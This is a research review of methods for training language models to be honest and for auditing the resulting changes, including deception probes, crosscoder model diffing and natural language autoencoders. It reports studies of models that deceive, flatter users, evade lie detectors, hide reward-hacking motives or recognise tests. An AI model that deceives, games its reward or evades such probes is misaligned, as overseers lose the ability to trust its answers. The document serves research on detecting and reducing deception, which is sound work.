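In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, probes provide the only honesty signal. The researchers first fitted the probes on labelled replies from the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, where the prompt encourages the model to lie about a fact. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for up to 30 steps:

1. The model replies to 16 prompts from the same dataset, eight from the honest class and eight from the dishonest one.
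2. The probes score the activations at the tokens of each reply, in layers 20 to 35.
3. A LoRA update changes the model to reduce the loss.
4. The researchers update the probes on the original labelled replies, using the changed model's activations.

The loss is

L = L_probe + β·L_KL, where L_probe = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)).

T is the set of tokens in the replies, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k, which is positive if the probe classifies the token as dishonest. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The researchers combine this loss across the 16 layers. L_KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and its weight β is 16.

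The loss pushes the activations of every reply toward the honest side, even if the reply is a lie. It has no term that rewards correct or truthful answers, so the model's statements become more truthful only if the change in activations has that effect.

The researchers tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its beliefs. They trained separate versions against a single linear probe, a set of linear probes, and a set of 16 nonlinear probes. The paper gives no error bars for honesty, so the intervals here come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions.

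| Training signal | Honesty on MASK | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 | – |
| One linear probe | 0.63 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) |
| 16 nonlinear probes | 0.70 | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.36) |
| A set of linear probes | 0.75 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |

For the single linear probe, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.47 × 0.53/100 + 0.63 × 0.37/100) ≈ 0.07.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same prompts, so the real standard error is probably somewhat smaller. The gap between 0.63 and 0.75 is less than two standard errors, so the ranking of the probes is uncertain.

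The way the researchers chose the final models is a bigger problem. They saved a checkpoint after each step and, among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general tests, picked the one with the highest honesty on these same 100 prompts. If 30 checkpoints all had a true honesty of 0.60 and independent errors of 0.05, the best would score about 0.70 by luck alone. The real bias should be smaller, because the checkpoints answered the same prompts and neighbouring ones are nearly the same model. Some of the gain is likely real, but it is probably overstated. Scoring the chosen checkpoints on new MASK prompts would remove this bias.

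### Which kinds of honesty improved

The training data contained only instructed lies, so it did not include most of the kinds of pressure in MASK. The paper gives scores by category for two of the trained models.

| Kind of pressure | Original | One linear probe | 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a misleading text | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Write disinformation | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
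| Stand by an earlier falsehood | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Deny a known fact | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Contradict a fact given in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Invent statistics | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Each category has about 17 prompts on average, so a single score has a standard error of up to 0.12, and most of the individual differences are weak evidence on their own. But no category got worse in either model, and nearly all improved. A change that affects many kinds of honesty explains this more easily than a habit limited to factual questions.

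That change could still come from the model following instructions to deceive less often, since many MASK prompts also contain such instructions. In one example, the system prompt makes the model a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, and the user asks whether members have targeted critics. The original model answers no, although it answers yes when asked neutrally. The model trained with one linear probe answers yes. The general tests included one of instruction following, so a large overall decline in following instructions is unlikely, but the model could have become less likely to follow them only when told to deceive.

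After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes on Liars' Bench and tested them on 250 honest and 250 dishonest replies from the same source. The AUROC was 0.99 for the original model, 0.98 for the model trained with one linear probe and 0.99 for the one trained with 16 nonlinear probes. Training therefore hadn't erased the distinction between honest and dishonest replies.

The same kind of probe did much worse on MASK, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and 0.72 and 0.69 after. The improvement in honesty appeared on MASK, so the 0.98–0.99 figures provide little evidence about what caused it. Training may have affected a representation that these probes detect poorly on MASK, or it may have improved honesty there in another way.

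### The missing honesty controls

The appendices contain several useful controls, but only for models trained to be less harmful. These include comparisons with preference training on outputs and with steering, and an attempt to undo the training by removing refusal directions. The honesty experiment has no output-trained control and no ablation of the learned change.

An output-trained control would match the original experiment but train the model on honest replies instead of probe scores. If the control model improved as much on MASK, targeting the representation would have made no difference to the result. Without the ablation, the broad improvement could come from one change or many.

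The harmfulness results are a reason to run both probe training and preference training. On Mistral 7B with small datasets, training against probes gave a better trade-off between safety and general performance than preference training, but the two were about equal with 5,000 pairs. The safety was also fragile in one of the probe-trained Llama models, where fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the average harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed (0.11 to 0.12).

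The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe-trained model started from a version of Llama without its usual refusals. Honesty might also be more robust. But a disposition is supposed to be stable, and nobody has reported whether the MASK gain would persist after the same harmless fine-tuning.

### Representation Tuning and its output-trained control

An earlier and smaller study does include an output-trained control. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained Llama-2-13b-chat on simple true-or-false questions. One version learned to move its activations toward an honesty direction v in layers 11 to 17, with the loss

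0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2,

plus a smaller loss on the answer itself. The first term is 0.25 when the activation h is at right angles to v and 0 when they point the same way. The control learned only to give the correct answer, A or B.

The held-out tests included 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that gave the model a motive to lie, such as a commission for selling holidays at a dirty resort. Two other language models judged whether the trained model's reply or the original's was more honest. The table shows the trained models' wins and losses, leaving out ties.

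| Test | Judge | Trained toward the direction | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally ambiguous questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13–3 (p = 0.03) | 6–6 (p = 1.00) |
| Morally ambiguous questions | GPT-4 | 12–3 (p = 0.04) | 6–7 (p = 0.84) |
| Motive to lie | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15–4 (p = 0.03) | 7–5 (p = 0.68) |
| Motive to lie | GPT-4 | 16–2 (p = 0.002) | 8–3 (p = 0.21) |

Training on simple facts made the model's open-ended replies more honest when it targeted the internal direction, but had no detectable effect on them when it targeted the answers. In a direct comparison, the model trained on the direction also did better than the one trained on the answers.

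However, the control's training data contained less information. Ackerman found the direction v by contrasting correct answers from a persona told to be honest with wrong answers from one told to be dishonest, so v contained information about instructed dishonesty. The control was trained only on neutral questions and correct letters. A fairer control would be trained to imitate longer replies written under the honest persona. The two versions also changed different parts of the layers.

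It's also unclear whether the model became more honest, because the judges compared how honest the replies seemed and nobody checked the model's beliefs. Ackerman describes the tuned model's "compulsive earnestness", which sounds more like a change of character than an increase in honesty. Ackerman also had the impression that the tuned models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, which counts somewhat against the idea that they had a stable disposition.

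### Similar behaviour from different internal changes

Sycophancy experiments offer a better-matched comparison between training on outputs and training on activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired each question with a version in which the user favours a wrong answer. Output training taught the model to answer the second version as it had answered the first. Activation training instead minimised the average of

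‖h(with opinion) − h₀(without opinion)‖²

over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, where h₀ comes from the original model. Neither method tells the model which answer is correct.

Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after activation training and 79.5% after output training, with 95% intervals of about one point either way. The two methods also had similar results on Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 62.1% to 73.3% with activation training and 74.0% with output training. The test questions came from MMLU, which was not in the training data, but the pressure was the same as in training.

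In Gemma 3 4B, activation training brought the activations for the two versions of a question closer together, as intended, while output training moved them further apart. An equal gain in behaviour therefore doesn't imply the same internal change.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared the directions of these changes in Gemma-3-4B. They trained three versions to match internal targets (the residual stream, the attention patterns, and the activations of the feed-forward blocks) and a fourth to match outputs. For each version, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts.

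At layer 13, the shifts from the three internally trained versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the feed-forward output. Their similarity to the shift from output training was near zero, and at layer 28 it was negative (−0.22 to −0.45). Ordinary instruction tuning didn't produce the common direction either. These results are good evidence that training on different internal targets can produce much the same change, but they also mean that experiments on internally trained models may be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary, output-based honesty training.

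Gautam and colleagues also offer causal evidence. They added each direction to the original model at one layer, then subtracted the resulting shift in the residual stream at a later layer. This removed essentially the whole effect for all four methods. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, so subtracting the full shift should cancel the effect almost by construction.

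In another test, they copied a single activation at layer 26 from the version trained on residual activations into the original model. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts where internal training had corrected the answer. Layer 26 is fairly late, so the activation may already contain the corrected answer. If it does, the result shows where the answer ends up but not how training changed it.

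The common direction also did little to reduce another kind of sycophancy, so a mechanism shared by several training methods is not necessarily shared across different kinds of task. In Gemma-3-4B, training on residual activations reduced the effect of a user's suggested answer on MMLU from 0.520 to 0.001, but the sycophancy rate on a separate benchmark from Anthropic fell only from 90.4% to 76.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on attention patterns reduced the effect of the suggested answer from 0.202 to 0.016, but the sycophancy rate on the Anthropic benchmark fell only from 93.9% to 90.2%.

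Output training can also transfer. When Gautam and colleagues used it to make Gemma-3-27B resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the model's sycophancy fell to 42% of its original level. But using it to keep the model calm under repeated rejection raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. The researchers think transfer depends on whether both situations call for the same response.

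### Overlap between self and other

Training the internal representation can also reduce deception without using a truth or honesty direction. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) used a scenario in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. Bob asks which room the object is in, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with a cheap object.

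The training used pairs of prompts that differ only in who wants the object and receives the advice. The model recommends a room to itself in one prompt and to Bob in the other. The loss was the mean squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at one layer's attention output. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
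|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenario, new rooms and objects | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Seven rewordings, average | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Treasure Hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape Room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

The last two scenarios differed most from the training prompts. The gain transferred to them almost completely in the larger models, but in Mistral it transferred only partly to one and not at all to the other. Prompting the models to be honest to Bob had almost no effect in the original scenario, so the training did more than reproduce the effect of that instruction.

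Still, all four tests involve a rival who wants something the model also wants, so a model could pass them all by habitually directing him to it. The training may also have removed the reason to lie, by making Bob's goals count as the model's own, without strengthening the link between what the model represents as true and what it says. Such a change might not reduce flattery or invented statistics, which Carauleanu and colleagues didn't test. The models could still tell themselves and Bob apart. When asked where Bob thought an object was, they answered correctly at least 95% of the time on average.

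The internal measurements don't match the behaviour well either. In Gemma, the average difference between self and other activations in the feed-forward layers was 0.527 both before and after training, even though deception fell by about 90 points. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.7. In Mistral, the feed-forward difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078, but deception in Treasure Hunt stayed the same. The study also has no control trained on outputs and no comparison with unrelated fine-tuning, so it's hard to say how much the overlap matters.

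### Training a model to lie detectably

The LessWrong forum post *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* tried to make a model's lies easier to detect rather than less frequent. The author trained a deception probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie. The author then fine-tuned the model so that the probe would separate honest from deceptive replies more clearly, while penalizing large changes to the model's output.

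The probe improved on held-back role-playing examples but got worse at detecting deception elicited in other ways. Those other tests included factual questions with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and an insider-trading scenario on which the probe had already failed before fine-tuning. Using a LoRA rank of 32 instead of 64 reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

The author gives 5 to 1 odds that the model learned to mark something about the role-playing data that has no meaningful connection to deception, rather than one real kind of deception that is rare in the other datasets. Either way, the training made the detected feature less general. This is one small experiment on one model, and it didn't measure whether the model became more honest. But it shows that sharpening an internal distinction on one task can make it less useful on others, so a higher AUROC on the training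 task is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Keeping the measure separate from the training signal

Training a model to improve a probe's readings makes those readings much weaker evidence. Suppose an honesty probe not used in training would improve with probability 0.9 if the model became more honest and 0.2 if it didn't. An improvement would then multiply the odds that the model became more honest by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If training directly rewards better readings, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.95, and the same improvement would multiply the odds by only 1.04. Such training can also produce evasion instead of honesty, as the title of Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates.

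Researchers have to check the result with a different probe from the one used in training, but the two probes' directions may be similar. If the directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving activations 5 units along the training probe's direction changes the second probe's reading by 3 units, even if nothing else about the model has changed. Researchers could estimate this effect by steering the original model by the same amount along the training probe's direction. Only a change beyond the one produced by steering would be additional evidence.

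The second probe also has to work on the held-out test before training. Detectors like those of Hopkins and colleagues transfer poorly to new kinds of lie, so a separate detector may be independent but too weak to help. The refit probe in the Qwen experiment, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK before any honesty training.

Another option is to use the detector less directly in training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a detector helps label replies, the labels are used to train a reward model, and the reward model is used to train the language model. The detector isn't part of the final loss, but it still influences which replies get rewarded, so its later readings aren't fully independent either.

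It is probably better to check with evidence that doesn't rely on probes, such as how honest the model is under kinds of pressure not used to train it or choose the checkpoint. The Qwen experiment comes fairly close, since MASK wasn't part of the loss, but its researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the model and to report how honest it was.

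## Model diffing without a direction chosen in advance

A probe can only detect the property that its labels describe. If honesty training changed something nobody thought to label, such as how much weight the model gives to a user's claimed expertise, truth probes might give the same readings before and after. In model diffing, researchers compare two versions of a model, look for any differences, and try to work out what each one does. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to software developers reviewing the changes in a new version instead of rereading all the code. They suggest that model diffing could have flagged, before release, the 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic.

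### Average differences on unrelated text

The simplest diff subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same text. The test proposed earlier, which removes the change that training made, would use text from the training tasks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses text unrelated to the training. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows.

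1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of general text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, average h_trained − h_original over all the passages. Call the result δ.
3. Turn δ into words. One way is to apply the model's final step, which converts activations into scores for the next token, directly to δ. Another is to insert δ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and see which word comes out.
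4. Add a multiple of δ to the trained model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read the replies.

Both models read the same passages, so whatever they represent in the same way cancels out of the difference between them, δ. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the words recovered from δ included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Steering with δ made the model answer an unrelated writing request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

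However, δ mostly contains what training added to nearly every input. A change that appears only when a user presses the model to lie would hardly register on random web text. Researchers could instead use prompts that apply this pressure, but then they would again decide in advance where to look.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The sparse autoencoders that Long and colleagues used to compare instructions approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

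h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ

Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, and fⱼ is how strongly the feature fires on the current token. For most features, fⱼ is zero. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

Researchers can compare two models by passing both models' activations on the same text through one autoencoder and ranking the features by how much their average fⱼ changed. But an autoencoder fitted only to the original model may have no feature for something that training created.

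A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models together. Each feature has a single strength fⱼ, which depends on both models' activations, and two directions, one for each model:

ĥ_original = b_original + Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(original)

ĥ_trained = b_trained + Σⱼ fⱼ·dⱼ(trained)

The crosscoder is fitted by minimising

L = ‖h_original − ĥ_original‖² + ‖h_trained − ĥ_trained‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ·(‖dⱼ(original)‖ + ‖dⱼ(trained)‖).

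The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small.

A feature that matters to only one model should have a direction of almost zero length in the other. With A for the length of its direction in the trained model and B for its length in the original, the usual score is

Δ = ½·[1 + (A − B) / max(A, B)].

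Lindsey and colleagues devised this score. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as specific to the original model if Δ is below 0.1, as shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to the trained model if Δ is above 0.9. A feature with A = 2 and B = 0.1 scores 0.975 and counts as specific to the trained model. With B = 1.8 it scores 0.55 and counts as shared. With B = 1 it scores 0.75 and falls in none of these classes.

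Other studies use different cut-offs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, fits new ones to the scores in each run, so counts of "new" features may not be comparable across papers.

### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty makes many features look specific to the trained model even though both models have them. This can happen in two ways.

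In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a weak feature from one model. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and the model's activation really contains an amount c of it. The crosscoder chooses a length d to minimise

(c − d)² + λ·d,

which gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 1, and suppose the trained model contains 1.2 of the feature and the original 0.4. The lengths come out as 0.7 and 0, so Δ is exactly 1. The feature appears to be new, although the original model had it at a third of the strength.

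In the other, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two, one for each model. The penalty on a shared feature is fⱼ times the sum of its two lengths. The two separate features, if they keep the same directions, have the same total penalty, so the loss is no lower for the correct description, a single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

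They check for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly new feature explains the original model's activations. For each model, they find the multiple β of the feature's contribution fⱼ·dⱼ(trained) that best fits the activations, then divide the original model's β by the trained model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33.

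In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder labelled as specific to the chat model failed a version of this check. A variant called BatchTopK largely avoids the problem. It drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active in each batch, so using two features where one would do leaves fewer for the rest of the batch.

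The researchers then tested whether the chat-specific features affect behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own output. At the start of replies, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. Over whole replies, the full dictionary closed only 59%, so a crosscoder can miss much of what training changed.

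Some chat-specific features are relevant to honesty. One fires when the user states something false, and others relate to the limits of the model's knowledge. About 40% of the chat-specific features fire mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. A diff of honesty training should therefore include those tokens, even though they contain no words about honesty.

Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Suppose a feature in the original model fires on a user's false claim only when the user asks for corrections, and after honesty training it fires every time. A crosscoder gives both models a single fⱼ, so it might represent the extra firing as a new feature. Researchers could then conclude that training created a representation when it only made an existing one more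 active.

### Crosscoders for small changes

Honesty training may change a model much less than chat training changes a base model, and an ordinary crosscoder is poor at finding small changes. Suppose each model's activation has a squared length of about 100 and the difference between them has a squared length of 1. A crosscoder that reconstructs both activations as their midpoint has a squared error of only 0.25 for each model, or 0.25% of the total squared length. Using its features to represent what the models share reduces the error more than using them to represent the difference.

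Jiralerspong and Bricken modify the crosscoder by reserving some features for each model alone. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version recovered more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. They designed it to compare unrelated models and used it to find features such as one in Qwen3-8B that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives.

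For two versions of the same model, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

L_Δ = ‖(h_trained − h_original) − Σⱼ fⱼ·(dⱼ(trained) − dⱼ(original))‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that they set aside for differences. In the example above, ignoring the difference would now leave this whole term unexplained. They also include 200,000 replies in the training text, half written by each version, and run both versions on all of them. Text on which the two versions would behave differently is more likely to reveal what changed.

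For each pair of models, they take the three features with the most extreme scores, steer with each, and read the texts that activate it most. They also steer the original model with these features. In models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, one feature controlled the harmful behaviour, and adding it to the original model produced similar behaviour. Training had apparently activated a capability the original model already had. The same test on an honesty feature would help with the ambiguity that Minder and colleagues describe, because if adding the feature makes the original model honest, its effect can't depend entirely on mechanisms that training created.

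A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the feature has equal length in both models, and none had a systematic effect when used for steering. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show what happens when the models differ only in ways unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

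### Differences in output probabilities

A diff can also do without activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = logit_trained(v after x) − logit_original(v after x).

With their recommended settings, they compute this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists.

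They tried this on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models (the models that grade replies during training) and to hide this. One bias was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The token "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language with its own bias) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities.

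If training had several effects, non-negative matrix factorisation can sort the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

On an honesty-trained model, this method might separate tokens for admitting mistakes from tokens for disagreeing with users. But it examines only the output, so two groups could come from one internal mechanism, or one group from several. It also picks up style. In a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the leading tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". If honesty training produced a similar list, it might reflect only more cautious phrasing.

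### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a single activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ(z). Training reduces the average of

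‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

so the verbalizer earns more reward for texts that contain what the reconstructor needs. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations. The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

In one of their examples, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method supported this. Deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave the answer, which the researchers interpret as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning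 to deceive. A deception probe might have fired on the same reply without revealing these details.

The descriptions also often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text.

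This method describes one model at a time. To compare the model before and after honesty training, researchers could describe the same token in both versions, ideally just before the answer on a prompt where only the original model lies. But an autoencoder built for the original model might misdescribe the trained one. If each version had its own autoencoder, some of the differences in the descriptions would come from the autoencoders.

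Descriptions of activations could also show whether a gain in honesty depends on the model recognising a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs of such recognition on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. If these signs became more common after honesty training, a higher score on an honesty test would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

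### Success on models with a known change

Researchers usually test these methods on deliberately altered models, so they know what the methods should find. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder study compares the base and chat versions of Gemma, whose differences aren't known in advance, so it doesn't provide a comparable success rate.

| Method | Test | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | An AI agent identifies the general aim of the training in 33 models | 91% | 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models |
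| Delta-Crosscoder | At least one feature controls the trained behaviour in 10 models | 10 of 10 | 6 for one older crosscoder, 4 or 5 for two others |
| Diff Mining | Tokens point to the 52 biases planted in one model | At least a third | None reported |
| Natural language autoencoders | An AI agent identifies the hidden motive of one model, without access to its training data | 12–15% of attempts | Under 3% with other tools |

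The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. In the first row, an agent could often pass by naming the topic of the training. When passing required a score of at least 4 out of 5, which took specific details, the success rate fell to 30%, compared with 1% for the best agent limited to chat. In the third row, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to biases. An auditor who saw "aluminum" and "atomic" without that list might not guess that the model tends to add atomic numbers to its answers.

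Most of these models also had unusually narrow training, which makes the change easier to find. When as much general text as training documents was mixed in, agents using the Activation Difference Lens no longer reached an average score of 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace in tests of the lens. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining did better than the lens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts general text to one part training documents, but they compared the two on only a single small model family trained on facts about cakes. A developer would probably mix honesty data with many other kinds of data, so the 91% is likely to be too optimistic for honesty training.

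### Traces of the training topic

If researchers applied the Activation Difference Lens to an honesty-trained model and recovered the words "honest", "admit" and "mistake", this would be weak evidence that the model is disposed to be honest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides good evidence that such traces are partly overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, the model can lower its training error by representing that subject all the time.

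The researchers tested this by resetting the component along δ, the operation proposed earlier for removing the effect of honesty training. In all three models, the reset made the trained model worse at predicting its training documents. In two, it also made the model better at predicting general text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that resetting almost any direction did some harm.

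As a stronger control than random directions, they used differences between the original model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. These differences probably lie in a part of the space that the model uses. Resetting along these directions had almost no effect in the other two models. A study of honesty training could use the same control.

A topic trace doesn't depend on which answers the training rewarded, either. A model trained on conversations where the assistant falsely insists it has been honest would presumably also acquire a trace of words about honesty. A model can also keep what it learned after the trace has faded. Mixing in general text made the traces much weaker in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, with only a modest loss of the false facts the researchers had taught them. The loss was larger in Llama 3.2 1B.

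The adapter signature described earlier also lets researchers tell two models apart without showing why they behave differently. A difference is evidence of a disposition only if it affects what the model says when the model has a reason to lie, across many kinds of situations.

### What a diff of honesty training would show

No one appears to have published a diff of an honesty-trained model. The closest work is on alignment training, which covers much more than honesty. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a crosscoder to sort features into those found only in the base model, only in its aligned version, or in both.

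The first thing to examine in such a diff would be where each changed feature fires. These invented figures show how much four features' average strength increased after honesty training, measured just before the model answers.

| Feature | Resisting flattery | Admitting errors | Not inventing statistics | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
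| C | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A shared change might look like feature A. B and C look like separate habits. D rose just as much on recipes, so it is more likely to be a trace of the training topic or a general effect of fine-tuning. Finding many features like B and C in the diff, and none like A, would be evidence for local changes.

Feature A would still need the removal test described earlier, because it could stand for an apologetic tone that happens to accompany honest answers. A researcher's label isn't enough to establish what a feature represents. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) identified 112 "deception features" in Qwen3-4B, but the test was whether the model would reveal a secret word after being told to keep it hidden. A model that keeps a secret hasn't necessarily said anything it represents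 as false. Strengthening the ten most common of these features made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it.

Failing to find a feature like A would not be strong evidence that the model lacks one. The audit with natural language autoencoders used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose dozens of odd habits all came from one motive, exploiting the supposed biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the shared motive. Even the natural language autoencoder's output mentioned reward models only when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, not when they trained it on one two-thirds of the way through.

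Model diffing would be particularly likely to miss stronger coupling. If training made later layers rely more on an existing truth feature, the diff would classify that feature as shared and unchanged. Any new features would appear in later layers, where the model combines truth with the pressure in the prompt. Most of the crosscoders described here read one middle layer, so researchers would have to repeat the diff at several layers and follow it with patching.

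Researchers would also need a comparison model, and choosing one is hard. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, as a control not designed for honesty. Training on Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, and the paper suggests that standard chat data may make models more honest. If so, the feature responsible for the gain could change in both the honesty-trained model and the control. Subtracting the control's diff from the honesty-trained model's would then remove the feature the researchers were looking for and leave mostly features related to the topic of the honesty data. It would be safer to report the features that changed in both models alongside those that changed in only one, and to test both groups by intervention.

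## Whether internal change tracks gains on held-out tests

If one internal change explains a model's gains in honesty, larger changes should usually come with larger gains. Researchers can check this by measuring both across many tests or many trained models. The most developed evidence of this kind comes from training that makes models worse, so it is only a comparison here.

### The correlation design

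Start with an honesty direction v of length 1, found without using the held-out tests. For held-out test i, the internal shift is

xᵢ = average of (h_trained − h_original)·v

over the test's prompts, with both models reading the same text. The gain yᵢ is the rise in the model's honesty rate on that test. The Pearson correlation between shift and gain is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

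The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. Researchers can also compare separately trained models, with one shift and one overall gain for each, or successive checkpoints from one training run.

A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee a high correlation between internal change and gains across tests. If training adds 1 to the log-odds of an honest answer on every test, the rate of honest answers rises from 50% to 73% on one test but only from 95% to 98% on another, so the same internal change produces gains of 23 and 3 points. Measuring gains in log-odds removes this difference, but if the shift is the same on every test, there is no variation left to correlate.

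### Misbehaviour that spreads

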